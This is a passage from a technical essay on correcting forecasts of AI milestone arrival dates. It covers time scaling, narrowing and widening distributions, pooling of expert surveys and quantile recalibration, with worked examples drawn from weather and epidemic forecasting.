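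The multiplier also corrects a single storyline, not a stated distribution. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than his model's December 2028 and much later than the scenario's date. A pace of 75% is therefore no reason to multiply his waiting times by 1.33. Kokotajlo used the result more cautiously in the August forecasts. Because of it, he moved his date for an "Automated Coder" (an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers) one month earlier. That left his 10%, 50% and 90% dates at January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030, according to Lifland and colleagues.

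The direction reversed in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They judged that this speed-up had come five months earlier than in the scenario. In August even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given it less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

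The 1.7 measures speed against past progress, while the earlier 75% measures it against the scenario, so the two are not comparable. But the five-month lead can be converted to a value of c. The world reached in 19 months what the scenario had placed about 24 months after publication, so c is about 0.8 on this measure. Three months earlier, the broader set of measures had shown a pace of 75%, which implies a c of 1.33. The new figure rests mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the pace is changing too quickly for one constant factor to describe it.

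### Where the clock starts

A time-scaling correction depends on the starting point from which the waits are counted, but not on the unit of time. *Modelling time to event with observations made at arbitrary times* (2011) proves that a change of unit alters only the constant term of an accelerated failure time model, not the effect of a covariate. To see the effect of the starting point, suppose that the forecaster in the running example formed their view two years before stating it, and that the analyst counts from then. The waits are 7, 12 and 22 years, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 4.9, 8.4 and 15.4. Counted from the day of the forecast, these are 2.9, 6.4 and 13.4 years, each 0.6 years less than if the scaling had started on that day. An earlier starting point thus adds a small constant shift to the scaling.

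The natural starting point for a new forecast is the day the forecaster made it. An old forecast is harder to handle, because the analyst must both correct it and account for the years that have passed without an arrival, and the order of these two steps changes the answer. The running example illustrates this six years on, with the milestone still outstanding and c = 0.7.

If the analyst multiplies the waiting time by 0.7 first, the corrected median is 7 years after the original forecast, with a 39% chance of arrival in the first six years. Removing that 39% and renormalizing the rest moves the median to 9.2 years after the forecast, or 3.2 years from now. If the analyst instead starts by removing the first six years from the stated distribution, this removes only 17% of the probability and moves the median to 11.25 years. The remaining wait is then 5.25 years, which becomes 3.7 years when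 multiplied by 0.7.

The two orders give results half a year apart because they count the time already spent differently. With c = 0.7, six real years bring as much progress as the forecaster expected in 6/0.7 ≈ 8.6 years. Scaling before conditioning treats all 8.6 years as used up, while conditioning before scaling treats only six that way. Both then multiply the remaining time by 0.7.

Scaling first is right if the forecaster misjudged the speed of progress from the beginning, so that progress was as fast in the past six years as it will be in the coming ones. It also matches the usual way of estimating c, since error ratios are measured from the day of the forecast to the day of arrival. Conditioning first is right if progress went as the forecaster expected until now and has only just sped up. It also suits a forecaster who states the updated distribution as a new forecast today, if such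 new forecasts tend to overestimate the wait by the same factor. The wait is then measured from today, and the earlier forecast no longer matters.

How much the order matters depends on the age of the forecast:

| Years since the forecast, no arrival | Median further wait, scaling first | Median further wait, conditioning first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 6 | 3.2 years | 3.7 years |
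| 12 | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 20 | 3.3 years | 3.0 years |

The two orders give the same result after 12 years, and their ranking is reversed after 20. The scaled curve gave a 97% chance that the milestone would have arrived by then, so it is more reasonable to doubt the factor than to argue about the order.

For *AI 2027*, the choice of starting date changes the result by about half a year. In mid-August 2026, the scenario's date for automated coding was four and a half months away. Dividing that remainder by 0.75 gives February 2027, whereas the group's calculation from the date of publication gives August 2027. The February date would be right only if the world had kept pace with the scenario until August 2026, but the 75% estimate implies that it had already fallen behind. The acceleration reported in November is different because it began recently. An analyst who accepts it should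 first work out how far progress had come by autumn 2026, then apply the new speed only to the remaining distance.

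## Narrowing or widening the distribution

Time scaling keeps the forecaster's proportional spread, so correcting that spread is a separate step. The term "compressing" a timeline tends to obscure this because people use it for three different operations, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It can mean time scaling, which pulls every date towards the present, or narrowing one milestone's distribution around its median. It can also mean pulling the medians of different milestones towards each other, so that forecasts of 3 and 35 years end up closer together.

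### Narrowing one forecast

Suppose an analyst moves the running example's median from 10 years to 7 and also halves the spread in years. The 10% date was 5 years before the median and the 90% date 10 years after it, so they end up 2.5 years before and 5 years after. The quantiles become 4.5, 7 and 12 years, and the corrected distribution is

G(t) = F(2t − 4).

At t = 2 this equals F(0), which is zero, so the correction gives arrival in the first two years zero probability, although the forecaster never ruled it out. It also cuts the chance of arrival by year 3 from 1.3% to 0.15%. Arrival by any date before year 4 becomes less likely than the forecaster said, even though the correction was meant to bring the milestone forward.

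The trouble comes from measuring the spread in years. If the analyst keeps a share k of the spread, each stated date q moves to 7 + k(q − 10). The additive shift and time scaling are both special cases:

| Share of the spread kept | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | Where the start of the stated curve lands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (additive shift of 3 years) | 2, 7, 17 | 3 years in the past |
| 0.7 (time scaling) | 3.5, 7, 14 | The day of the forecast |
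| 0.5 | 4.5, 7, 12 | 2 years in the future |

Keeping more than 0.7 of the spread puts some probability in the past, while keeping less leaves the near future with none. An analyst who wants a narrower distribution can instead shrink the spread in log time, which leaves some probability on every future date. Halving the log standard deviation from 0.541 to 0.270 gives 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of about 4.9, 7 and 9.9 years.

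Only underconfident forecasters need this treatment. A run of early arrivals calls for moving the centre instead.

### Pulling medians together

The log-time slope describes how the log of actual waiting times rises with the log of stated medians. As a correction, it replaces a stated median m with a corrected median M:

ln M = a + b ln m.

If the slope b is 1, the correction is time scaling, and a is the log of the scaling factor. If b is 0, every milestone gets the same median. If b is between 0 and 1, the correction shortens long forecasts by a larger proportion than short ones.

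Take a slope of 0.7, purely as an illustration, and set a = 0.334 so that a 10-year median still becomes 7. The 2016 survey supplies three medians to try it on:

| Milestone | Stated median | Corrected median | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 years | 3.0 years | 1.00 |
| Running example | 10 years | 7.0 years | 0.70 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 years | 16.8 years | 0.48 |

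The correction reduces the ratio of the longest wait to the shortest from almost 12 to 5.6. The poker forecast, which was about right, does not change, whereas a constant factor of 0.7 would have cut it to 2.1 years. The correction also lengthens forecasts shorter than about three years, so a one-year median becomes 1.4 years. An analyst should adjust very short forecasts only if there is evidence that they tend to be too early.

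### Why a low slope does not narrow a forecast

The slope comes from comparing milestones with different stated medians, so it doesn't measure how far outcomes scatter around the fitted line. Applying the same formula to every quantile of a single forecast would therefore narrow the forecast without justification. The running example would become 4.3, 7 and 11.4 years, and its log standard deviation would fall from 0.541 to 0.379, even though a low slope often goes with a large scatter.

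One common cause of a low slope is noise in the stated medians. Suppose that medians of 3, 10 and 35 years are typical, so that stated log medians have a standard deviation of about 1.23 across milestones. Suppose also that 30% of their variance is error unrelated to the true centres. The slope is then 0.7, because a forecast that is unusually long is partly long by mistake. But the analyst still doesn't know how large the mistake was for any one milestone. That doubt has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 × 1.23² = 0.32. If the forecaster's own spread would have been right for someone who knew the true centre, the total variance is

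0.541² + 0.32 = 0.61,

which is a log standard deviation of 0.78. The corrected quantiles are 2.6, 7 and 19 years, a much wider range than the 4.3 to 11.4 that came from applying the slope to every quantile.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) gives an example that amounts to the extreme case. Outcomes vary around a centre with variance 1, and the centre itself varies from case to case with variance 1. A forecaster who knows the centre in each case is calibrated with a forecast variance of 1. A forecaster who knows nothing about where the centre is in a given case must give the same central value every time, which corresponds to a slope of zero, and is calibrated only with a forecast variance of 2.

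Narrowing would be right in one case, where progress accelerates so that every possible wait shrinks according to the same formula. The formula then applies to each quantile, and the 4.3 to 11.4 range is correct. The scatter around the line would have a log standard deviation of about 0.38 under pure acceleration and 0.78 under noise. A record of past forecasts can therefore help to distinguish the two explanations, provided the analyst estimates the scatter rather than deducing it from the slope.

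### The two-part correction from weather forecasting

Weather forecasters estimate separate corrections for a forecast's centre and spread. They run one or more models several times to produce a collection of forecasts, called an ensemble, and treat its spread as a measure of uncertainty. Ensembles tend to be biased and too narrow. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) proposed a correction with one equation for the centre and another for the variance, known as ensemble model output statistics or nonhomogeneous regression. *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration* (Siegert, Sansom and Williams, 2015) uses a simple form in which the corrected centre is a linear function of the ensemble's mean and the corrected variance is a linear function of the ensemble's variance.

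For arrival dates the natural version is in log time. With m for the stated median and s for the stated log standard deviation,

corrected centre = a + b ln m

corrected variance = u + v s².

The corrections discussed so far are special cases:

| Correction | Centre | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Time scaling by a factor c | ln c + ln m | s² |
| Log-time slope, spread unchanged | a + b ln m | s² |
| Log-time slope applied to every quantile | a + b ln m | b²s² |
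| Halving the spread in log time | a + ln m | s²/4 |
| Ignoring the stated spread | a + b ln m | u |

The coefficient v measures how much the forecaster's stated uncertainty should influence the corrected width. If milestones with wide stated ranges are no harder to date than those with narrow ones, v is near zero and every forecast gets the same log width. Similarly, when Gneiting and colleagues corrected forecasts of sea level pressure for one day in May 2000, the fit to the previous 40 days of data gave the ensemble's spread a weight of 0.00. That day's ensemble for an airport in British Columbia spanned 13.1 millibars, and the corrected interval with the same nominal coverage was 4.6 millibars wide. The method can thus narrow an individual forecast even when forecasts are too narrow on average.

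Their results also show the danger of correcting only the centre. When they corrected each of the ensemble's five models with its own regression, the models moved closer together, and the ensemble became even more overconfident than it was uncorrected. The two-part correction gave intervals with accurate coverage. It also improved the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards narrow and accurate distributions, by 16% over the ensemble of individually corrected models.

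*Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (2026) applies the method to forecasts from Pangu, an AI weather model. For forecasts without a full ensemble, the paper measures spread by comparing the latest run with runs from 12 and 24 hours earlier, and models the logarithm of the corrected spread. An analyst of AI timelines could similarly measure spread by comparing successive surveys, although a change between surveys can reflect different respondents as well as real uncertainty.

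Weather services have thousands of past forecasts, but AI forecasting has at best a few dozen resolved milestones from which to estimate four coefficients. These milestones also provide less information than their number suggests, because the seven with stated quantiles of 5, 10 and 20 years all have the same m and s, and so cannot be used on their own to estimate b or v. With a small record, it is safer to fix v at 1, which accepts the forecaster's relative uncertainty, and to estimate only a, u and perhaps b.

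The fitting method can also affect the width. Gneiting and colleagues found that maximum likelihood made intervals too wide. Intervals meant to cover two thirds of temperatures covered 73% when fitted by maximum likelihood and 69% when fitted by minimising the ranked probability score. Siegert and colleagues cite later work that found little difference between the two methods. For AI milestones, maximum likelihood has the practical advantage that it can handle milestones that have not yet arrived, so slightly wide intervals may be acceptable.

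### When to widen

Even if the forecaster's spread was right, an uncertain correction makes the corrected distribution wider. Suppose the best estimate of the scaling factor is 0.7, with a log standard deviation of 0.5. This puts about two thirds of the probability on factors between 0.42 and 1.15, and leaves a 24% chance that the forecast should move later rather than earlier. The log of the corrected wait is the log of the stated wait plus the log of the factor. If the two are independent, their variances add:

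0.541² + 0.5² = 0.543 = 0.737².

The quantiles go from 3.5, 7 and 14 years to about 2.7, 7 and 18. Scaling had cut the 90% date from 20 years to 14, and this widening reverses most of that cut. If the log standard deviation of the factor were 0.62, the 90% date would return to 20 years, and only the early and middle dates would still reflect the correction.

The factor is uncertain because it is estimated from a limited number of milestones and because a past factor may not still hold. With 20 independent milestones and log error ratios that scatter by 0.541, the standard error of the mean is 0.541/√20 = 0.12. Adding that to the running example barely changes the quantiles, which become 3.4, 7 and 14.2. But AI milestones tend to arrive early or late together. If all 20 share half of the variance in their log error ratios, the standard error rises to 0.39. The rest of a figure like 0.5 has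 to come from doubt about whether a past factor will still hold. Such doubt is reasonable, since for *AI 2027*, different measures taken within a single year implied factors from about 0.8 to 1.67.

The corrected distribution should add only the uncertainty in the correction factor to the forecaster's stated uncertainty. The full scatter of past error ratios already includes the stated uncertainty, so adding all of it would count that uncertainty twice.

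Siegert and colleagues show how much difference this kind of widening can make. They corrected forecasts of annual mean temperature using the previous 25 years of forecasts and observations. When they treated the fitted coefficients as exact, their 90% intervals covered the outcome only 81% of the time. Allowing for uncertainty in the coefficients raised this to 89%. For a regression on n past forecasts, the variance around the line grows by the factor

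1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x is the new forecast, the xᵢ are the past ones and x̄ is their mean. The normal curve also gives way to a t-distribution, which has heavier tails.

The last term matters most for distant AI milestones. If the log medians of 20 past forecasts centre on 8 years with a standard deviation of 0.5, a new forecast of 8 years needs only 5% more variance, while a 36-year forecast, which lies three standard deviations away, needs 52% more. The 52% is a minimum because the formula assumes that the straight line still holds beyond the range of the data.

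When a correction has no exact formula, Siegert and colleagues draw past cases at random with replacement, refit the coefficients, repeat this many times and average the resulting curves. The same procedure works for milestones, including those that have not yet arrived, though an analyst should draw related milestones as a group. It can make forecasts too wide, as it did slightly in a test on daily temperatures near New York. But allowing for uncertainty in the coefficients did not make forecasts worse on average in any dataset they examined.

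### How pooling sets the width

Surveys and panels combine many people's curves into one, and the method they use determines much of the resulting curve's width before anyone applies a correction. Grace and colleagues average the researchers' probabilities at each date, which statisticians call a linear pool. Adamczewski takes the median probability at each date instead.

Consider three experts whose distributions all have the running example's shape, with medians of 5, 10 and 20 years. The median of the three curves is simply the middle expert's curve, while the mean is much wider:

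| Pooling method | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the curves | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Mean of the curves | 3.6 years | 10 years | 28 years |

*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula behind the difference. The variance of a mean pool is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. In log time, the three experts' own uncertainty contributes 0.29 to this variance and their disagreement, which the median pool leaves out, contributes 0.32.

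Adamczewski found the same pattern in the 2023 survey for all six questions he plotted, which included truck driving, surgery and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In each case, the median curve starts out later than the mean curve and eventually overtakes it, so it is more concentrated. The published mean curve for HLMI reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. His preferred curve, which uses the median, reaches them in 2048 and 2103. Counted from 2023, the 80% date is about 11 times as far away as the 20% date on the published curve and about 3 times as far on his. This comparison does not isolate the effect of using the median, because his curve also merges HLMI with the automation of all occupations.

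In the raw HLMI answers, the medians among respondents who supplied years were 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. A single person's forecast with these values would have a log standard deviation of about 0.9. The middle 70% of respondents put the 50% point between 7 and 50 years away, which implies a log standard deviation of about 0.95 between people. Disagreement between experts is therefore about as large as the typical expert's own uncertainty, and whether the combined forecast includes it depends on the pooling method.

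Averaging the dates instead does not work for this survey. The mean time until a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 780,000 years, while the median was 70, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. Adamczewski also tried averaging the logarithms of the odds, but that fails when respondents answer 0% or 100%. He prefers the median mainly because it gives the same curve whether one pools probabilities or dates, but his confidence that it is an improvement is "very low".

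Howerton and colleagues suggest choosing a pooling method based on what the disagreement represents. A mean pool suits experts who describe different ways the future could go, while quantile averaging or a median suits experts who give noisy estimates of the same distribution. AI surveys contain both kinds of disagreement. Some researchers expect a quick breakthrough and others a long plateau, but the wording of the question alone doubled the median wait for HLMI. A mean pool treats that wording effect as uncertainty about AI.

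Theory doesn't settle the choice either. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that averaging the probabilities of different forecasters who each have the right spread always produces a pool that is too wide. The extra width helps when individuals are overconfident, but *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, notes that a pool of overconfident experts who agree with each other may remain overconfident. Comparisons of pooling probabilities with pooling quantiles have had mixed results, according to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024). In epidemiology, Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* that simple mean pools tend to be too wide for short-term forecasts. For longer-term COVID-19 predictions, where the individual models were more overconfident, a mean pool that left out extreme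 values did best. AI timelines are longer still, which gives some reason to keep part of the width that comes from disagreement, but results over months are weak evidence about forecasts over decades.

An analyst should therefore estimate any widening from past forecasts pooled in the same way as the new one. Suppose past median pools were too narrow because they left out disagreement among experts, and this gave a fitted u of 0.32. Applying this u to the mean pool of the three experts would count their disagreement twice and move the 90% date from 28 years to about 35.

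## Remapping the stated probabilities from past calibration

For each correction so far, the analyst chooses the form in advance, such as a shift in years or a scaling factor, and uses past forecasts only to set the numbers. Quantile recalibration derives the form from past forecasts too. The analyst counts how often milestones had arrived by the dates to which forecasters gave 10%, 20% and so on, and relabels the corresponding dates in the next forecast with the observed frequencies. In *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) give an example in which only 80 of 100 past outcomes fell below the forecaster's 95% points, so the next 95% point becomes an 80% point.

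The method is now common in machine learning, but the idea is older. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (Graziani, Rosner and colleagues, 2019) credits an earlier version to Diebold, Hahn and Tay. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2021) cites a 1990 version for software reliability models, which forecast when a program will fail.

### Building the map

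For each past milestone, the analyst computes the probability integral transform (PIT) value, which is the probability the forecaster had given to the milestone arriving by its actual arrival date. The recalibration map R(p) is the share of these values at or below p. If F(t) is the forecaster's stated probability that a new milestone will arrive by date t, the corrected probability is G(t) = R(F(t)).

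Suppose nine past milestones had PIT values of 0.02, 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80. These numbers are invented, but they show the lateness that many AI forecasts have had, since seven of the nine are below 0.5. The analyst maps the smallest value to 1/10, the next to 2/10 and so on, and joins the points with straight lines. For the running example this gives:

| Stated probability | Corrected probability | Years from the forecast |
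|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 3.3 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.1 |
| 9% | 30% | 4.8 |
| 12% | 40% | 5.3 |
| 20% | 50% | 6.3 |
| 25% | 60% | 6.9 |
| 40% | 70% | 8.7 |
| 55% | 80% | 10.7 |
| 80% | 90% | 15.8 |

Remapping moves the 10%, 50% and 90% dates from 5, 10 and 20 years to about 3.3, 6.3 and 15.8 years. Time scaling with the same median would give 3.2, 6.3 and 12.7 years, so the two methods differ mainly in the 90% date.

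The steps are tenths rather than ninths because nine values divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten gaps. If the next milestone resembles the past ones, its PIT value is equally likely to fall into any of the ten. Kuleshov and colleagues use the share of past values at or below the stated probability, which would map 0.80 to 9/9 and give arrival within 15.8 years a corrected probability of 100%. The choice of method matters with only nine past cases, though it would hardly matter with thousands.

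The proof that the method works takes one line. Let U be the PIT value of the next milestone under the stated forecast, and suppose that R(u), the true probability that U is at most u, is continuous and rises throughout. Under the corrected forecast the PIT value is R(U), and

P( R(U) ≤ p ) = P( U ≤ R⁻¹(p) ) = R( R⁻¹(p) ) = p.

The corrected PIT values therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. This holds on average over all milestones, but not necessarily for any particular kind of milestone. It also requires the analyst to know R exactly and the next milestone to come from the same population as the past ones.

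### Beyond the last observed value

The nine values give no information about how arrivals are distributed beyond the stated 80% point, which is 15.8 years in the running example. The straight line from there to 100% halves the stated probability of any longer wait, so a 10% chance of a wait longer than 20 years becomes 5%. The halving comes from assuming that the last gap holds a tenth of the probability, and the shape of the curve beyond the 80% point is the forecaster's own assumption.

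None of the nine values exceeded 0.80, but this is not surprising, since a forecaster with a perfectly accurate late tail would produce that result 13% of the time (0.8⁹ = 0.13). There is also too little data at the early end, where a single milestone determines how much the map raises probabilities below the stated 2% point.

The never mass, the probability that a milestone never arrives, needs separate treatment. If a stated curve levels off at 80%, the map raises that to 90% and so cuts the never mass from 20% to 10%. But all nine past milestones arrived, so they can't be used to estimate how often milestones never arrive. It is safer to apply the map only to the distribution of dates assuming arrival, and to leave the never mass as the forecaster stated it. The analyst must then compute the past PIT values from distributions that also assume arrival.

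### Quantile mapping in climate science

Climate scientists use a method with a similar name, quantile mapping, that changes values rather than probabilities. It needs two long-run distributions, one of what a model produced and one of what observers measured at the same place. If a model exceeds 25°C on a tenth of summer days and the real station exceeds 28°C on a tenth, the method replaces a modelled 25°C with 28°C. In symbols, a modelled value x becomes

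F_obs⁻¹( F_model(x) ).

In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) use a simpler correction of this type to forecast the first hard frost of autumn at 103 places in Norway and nearby regions. They adjust the forecast temperatures to match historical means and standard deviations, then take the date on which each forecast first falls below freezing. For a 46-day forecast, the correction reduced an error score from 0.124 to 0.085.

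The temperature correction works because temperature has a daily record. A milestone such as folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant is first reached only once, so it has no long-run distribution of arrival dates. An analyst could pool different milestones and match the distribution of stated medians to the distribution of actual waits. But this ignores which forecast belongs to which outcome, so it would stretch or shrink the medians in the same way even if they were unrelated to the outcomes.

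In the earlier example of noisy medians, 30% of the variance in stated log medians was noise, and the correct log-time slope was 0.7. Matching the two distributions would instead give a slope of 0.94, the ratio of their standard deviations (1.16/1.23), and would leave most of the noise uncorrected.

### Maps with one or two parameters

When there are few past milestones, an analyst can choose a smooth formula for R and estimate only its one or two parameters. Each formula implies an assumption about how the forecaster's error changes over time.

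The proportional hazards map is

R(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The hazard is the chance that the milestone arrives in the next short period, given that it hasn't arrived yet. This map multiplies the hazard by k at every date, so it assumes the forecaster underestimated the hazard by the same factor in year 1 and year 30. If the forecaster's hazard is constant, the map is identical to scaling time by 1/k. The maximum likelihood estimate of k is the number of milestones divided by the sum of −ln(1 − u) over their PIT values u. For the nine values, this is 9/3.72 = 2.4.

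The proportional odds map multiplies the odds of arrival by each date, p/(1 − p), by a constant θ:

R(p) = θp / (1 − p + θp).

For this map, the maximum likelihood estimate of θ makes the corrected PIT values average 0.5, which gives 4.1 for the nine values. The corrected hazard is 4.1 times the stated hazard at first, 1.6 times at the stated median and almost the same at very late dates. The map therefore suits a forecaster who did not foresee a nearby breakthrough, but whose expectations would be about right if it failed to happen.

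Gneiting and Ranjan remap stated probabilities with the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. They designed the method for pooled forecasts, but it also works on a single one. *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2015) interprets this curve as a calibration function and extends it to mixtures of beta curves, which are more flexible but have more parameters to estimate.

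When α = 1, the beta map is the proportional hazards map with k = β, and when β is also 1, it changes nothing. β determines the effect on late dates, where the map multiplies the hazard by about β, and α determines the effect on early dates. The nine values give α = 0.82 and β = 2.05. When α is below 1, the map raises a date's probability by a factor that grows without limit as the date approaches the day of the forecast. Rumack and colleagues warn that a beta curve can therefore be far from the truth in the tails even when it fits well elsewhere.

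Beta calibration is a different formula with a confusingly similar name. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) uses it for the probability of a single event. The formula sets the corrected log odds to c + a ln p − b ln(1 − p). When a = b = 1, this is the proportional odds map with c = ln θ.

Cunen and colleagues propose a map based on the bell curve. For a single forecast it is

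R(p) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − μ) / σ ).

For a lognormal forecast with median m and log standard deviation s, the remapping shifts the log median by μs and multiplies the log standard deviation by σ. This resembles the two-part correction from weather forecasting, except that the shift in the median depends on the forecaster's own uncertainty, so a forecast with a narrow range changes little. For small samples, Cunen and colleagues replace the outer normal distribution with a Student-t distribution.

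All these maps use the same nine values, but they give different results for the running example. The last column applies each map directly to a separate forecast that has a 20% never mass:

| Map | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Never mass of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines between the nine points | 3.3 years | 6.3 years | 15.8 years | 10% |
| Proportional hazards, k = 2.4 | 3.9 years | 6.9 years | 11.7 years | 2% |
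| Proportional odds, θ = 4.1 | 3.5 years | 6.3 years | 13.0 years | 6% |
| Beta, α = 0.82 and β = 2.05 | 3.6 years | 6.7 years | 12.0 years | 3% |
| Bell curve, μ = −0.78 and σ = 0.86 | 3.6 years | 6.6 years | 11.9 years | 3% |
| Bell curve with Student-t | 3.4 years | 6.6 years | 12.5 years | 5% |

The 10% dates and the medians each agree to within about eight months, but the 90% dates differ by four years. The nine values contain too little information about late arrivals to show which 90% date is better. A smooth formula extends the pattern of the early arrivals into the late tail, which makes the tail look better supported than it is.

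### Errors that cancel in the total

A perfectly estimated map can still leave large errors in one part of the forecast. Suppose half the past forecasts were about software and half about robots. Software milestones tended to arrive early, and their PIT values had density 2(1 − u). Robot milestones tended to arrive late, with density 2u. Three quarters of the software milestones arrived before their stated medians, but only a quarter of the robot milestones did. The two densities average to exactly 1, so the pooled PIT values are uniform and quantile recalibration changes nothing. If the software forecasts also had shorter horizons, most arrivals in the next few years would be software milestones, and the forecasts for those years would be too late.

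Shahroudi and Kull demonstrate this in a simulation that mixes two groups of forecasts. Both groups give the right chance of exceeding a threshold, but they have opposite errors about how far above it the outcome will be. The pooled PIT values are uniform. The average calibration error above the threshold is 6.5 percentage points after quantile recalibration and 3.6 after a correction aimed at that region.

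Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, divide the range of outcomes into intervals and correct each one separately. For waiting times, the intervals might be 0 to 5 years, 5 to 10 years and more than 10 years. Their paper doesn't deal with AI milestones, but the same steps apply directly.

For each interval from a to b, the analyst takes only the milestones that arrived in it and computes a conditional PIT value,

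( F(t) − F(a) ) / ( F(b) − F(a) ).

The conditional PIT value is the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by t, assuming arrival within the interval. In the running example, a milestone that arrives after 3 years has a conditional PIT value of 0.013/0.10 = 0.13 in the first interval. The analyst then estimates a separate map for each interval. Wessel and Allen do this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls.

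The probabilities of the intervals also need correcting. The analyst applies a multiplier to each one and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the running example, the three intervals have probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%. Multipliers of 3, 1 and 1 would change these to 25%, 33% and 42% after rescaling. An iterative procedure finds multipliers for which the average corrected probability of each interval equals the share of past outcomes that fell in it. The analyst then joins the corrected pieces into a complete cumulative curve.

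Wessel and Allen tested the method on ten standard datasets of 768 to 45,730 cases, using two prediction models and five intervals. In the main experiment, outcome-conditional recalibration had the smallest average error within intervals on all ten datasets for both models. On the largest dataset, about proteins, a linear model's error within intervals, in hundredths, was 44.5 before correction, 32.8 after quantile recalibration and 0.06 after outcome-conditional recalibration. Quantile recalibration cut the overall error from 1.76 to 0.01 but left most of the error within intervals. On another dataset, about robot arm movements, quantile recalibration raised the linear model's error within intervals from 0.34 to 1.21.

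The improvement within intervals usually came with slightly worse overall calibration than quantile recalibration gave. Applying quantile recalibration as a second step mostly removed the difference.

Their other test concerned German electricity prices, which occasionally fall below zero when supply exceeds demand. Prices were negative in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020. A neural network forecast each hour's price a day ahead, and Wessel and Allen scored its forecasts for 2019 and 2020:

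| Method | Overall calibration error | Calibration error for negative prices | Ranked probability score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0009 | 0.0611 | 2.65 |
| Quantile recalibration | 0.0008 | 0.0636 | 2.67 |
| Recalibration conditional on the forecast | 0.0006 | 0.1290 | 2.78 |
| Outcome-conditional recalibration | 0.0004 | 0.0051 | 2.70 |

The original forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated overall and assigned about the right total probability to negative prices, but they exaggerated how far below zero prices would fall. Only the outcome-conditional method corrected this, reducing the error for negative prices by more than 90%. The original forecasts had the best ranked probability score, so improving calibration for negative prices slightly reduced accuracy.

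### The limits of a small record

An AI forecaster might similarly be well calibrated overall but badly wrong about arrivals within two years. But outcome-conditional recalibration needs far more cases than a record of AI milestones can provide. For electricity, Wessel and Allen re-estimated the maps every week from the previous 182 days, or 4,368 hourly prices. At the 2020 rate of 3.4%, about 150 of those prices would be negative. If thirty AI milestones were divided among five intervals, each map would have an average of six.

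A standard bound, which Shahroudi and Kull use for their tail map, shows how little six cases reveal. With m independent PIT values, the estimated map is within

√( ln(2/0.05) / 2m ) = 1.36/√m

of the true one everywhere, with 95% confidence. Six values give a margin of 55 percentage points, nine give 45 and thirty give 25. Reaching 5 points takes about 740. The margin covers the worst error anywhere on the curve, so the error at a typical point is smaller. Even so, a map from six values is close to a guess.

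Wessel and Allen set aside part of the smallest of the ten benchmark datasets, on the energy needs of buildings, to estimate the maps, which left about 35 cases per interval. The maps reduced the linear model's error within intervals from 29.1 to 6.4. Even a perfect forecast would have an error of about 4 because of sampling noise in a test set of that size. A few dozen independent cases per interval can therefore correct a very large fault, but they are barely enough to check the result.

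AI milestones are also not independent. If thirty milestones share half the variance in their log error ratios, they provide about as much information about the average error as two independent ones, or between four and five if they share a fifth. The intervals also fill with outcomes at different rates. No outcome of a 2016 forecast can fall in the "more than 20 years" interval until 2036, so the latest interval stays empty longest.

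Graziani and colleagues developed a recalibration method for dependent PIT values and tested it on an electronic circuit and on seasonal forecasts of El Niño. It models statistically how the values vary with conditions at the time of the forecast. The method requires a long archive of forecasts and outcomes and a system with no long-term drift, and AI forecasts meet neither requirement. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had already moved their dates earlier, so a map based on the 2016 or 2022 surveys could correct for lateness that newer forecasts no longer have.

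Simpler maps need less data, but they also have trouble with small samples. In simulations by Cunen and colleagues, three-parameter methods for combining two forecasts gave distributions that were too narrow when fitted to 20 past cases. The same methods were well calibrated with 1,000 cases, so the small sample caused the problem. Using the Student-t distribution greatly improved the method based on the normal distribution.

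The frost forecasts drew on 19 past years. After the temperature adjustment, a simple weighted average of two forecasts had an error score of 0.072. The three-parameter beta method scored 0.076, slightly worse than the 0.075 from using past frost dates alone. Without the adjustment, the forecasts had large biases and the beta method did better, scoring 0.075 against 0.084 for the weighted average. A flexible map can therefore be worth its extra parameters when the bias is large, even with about 20 cases.

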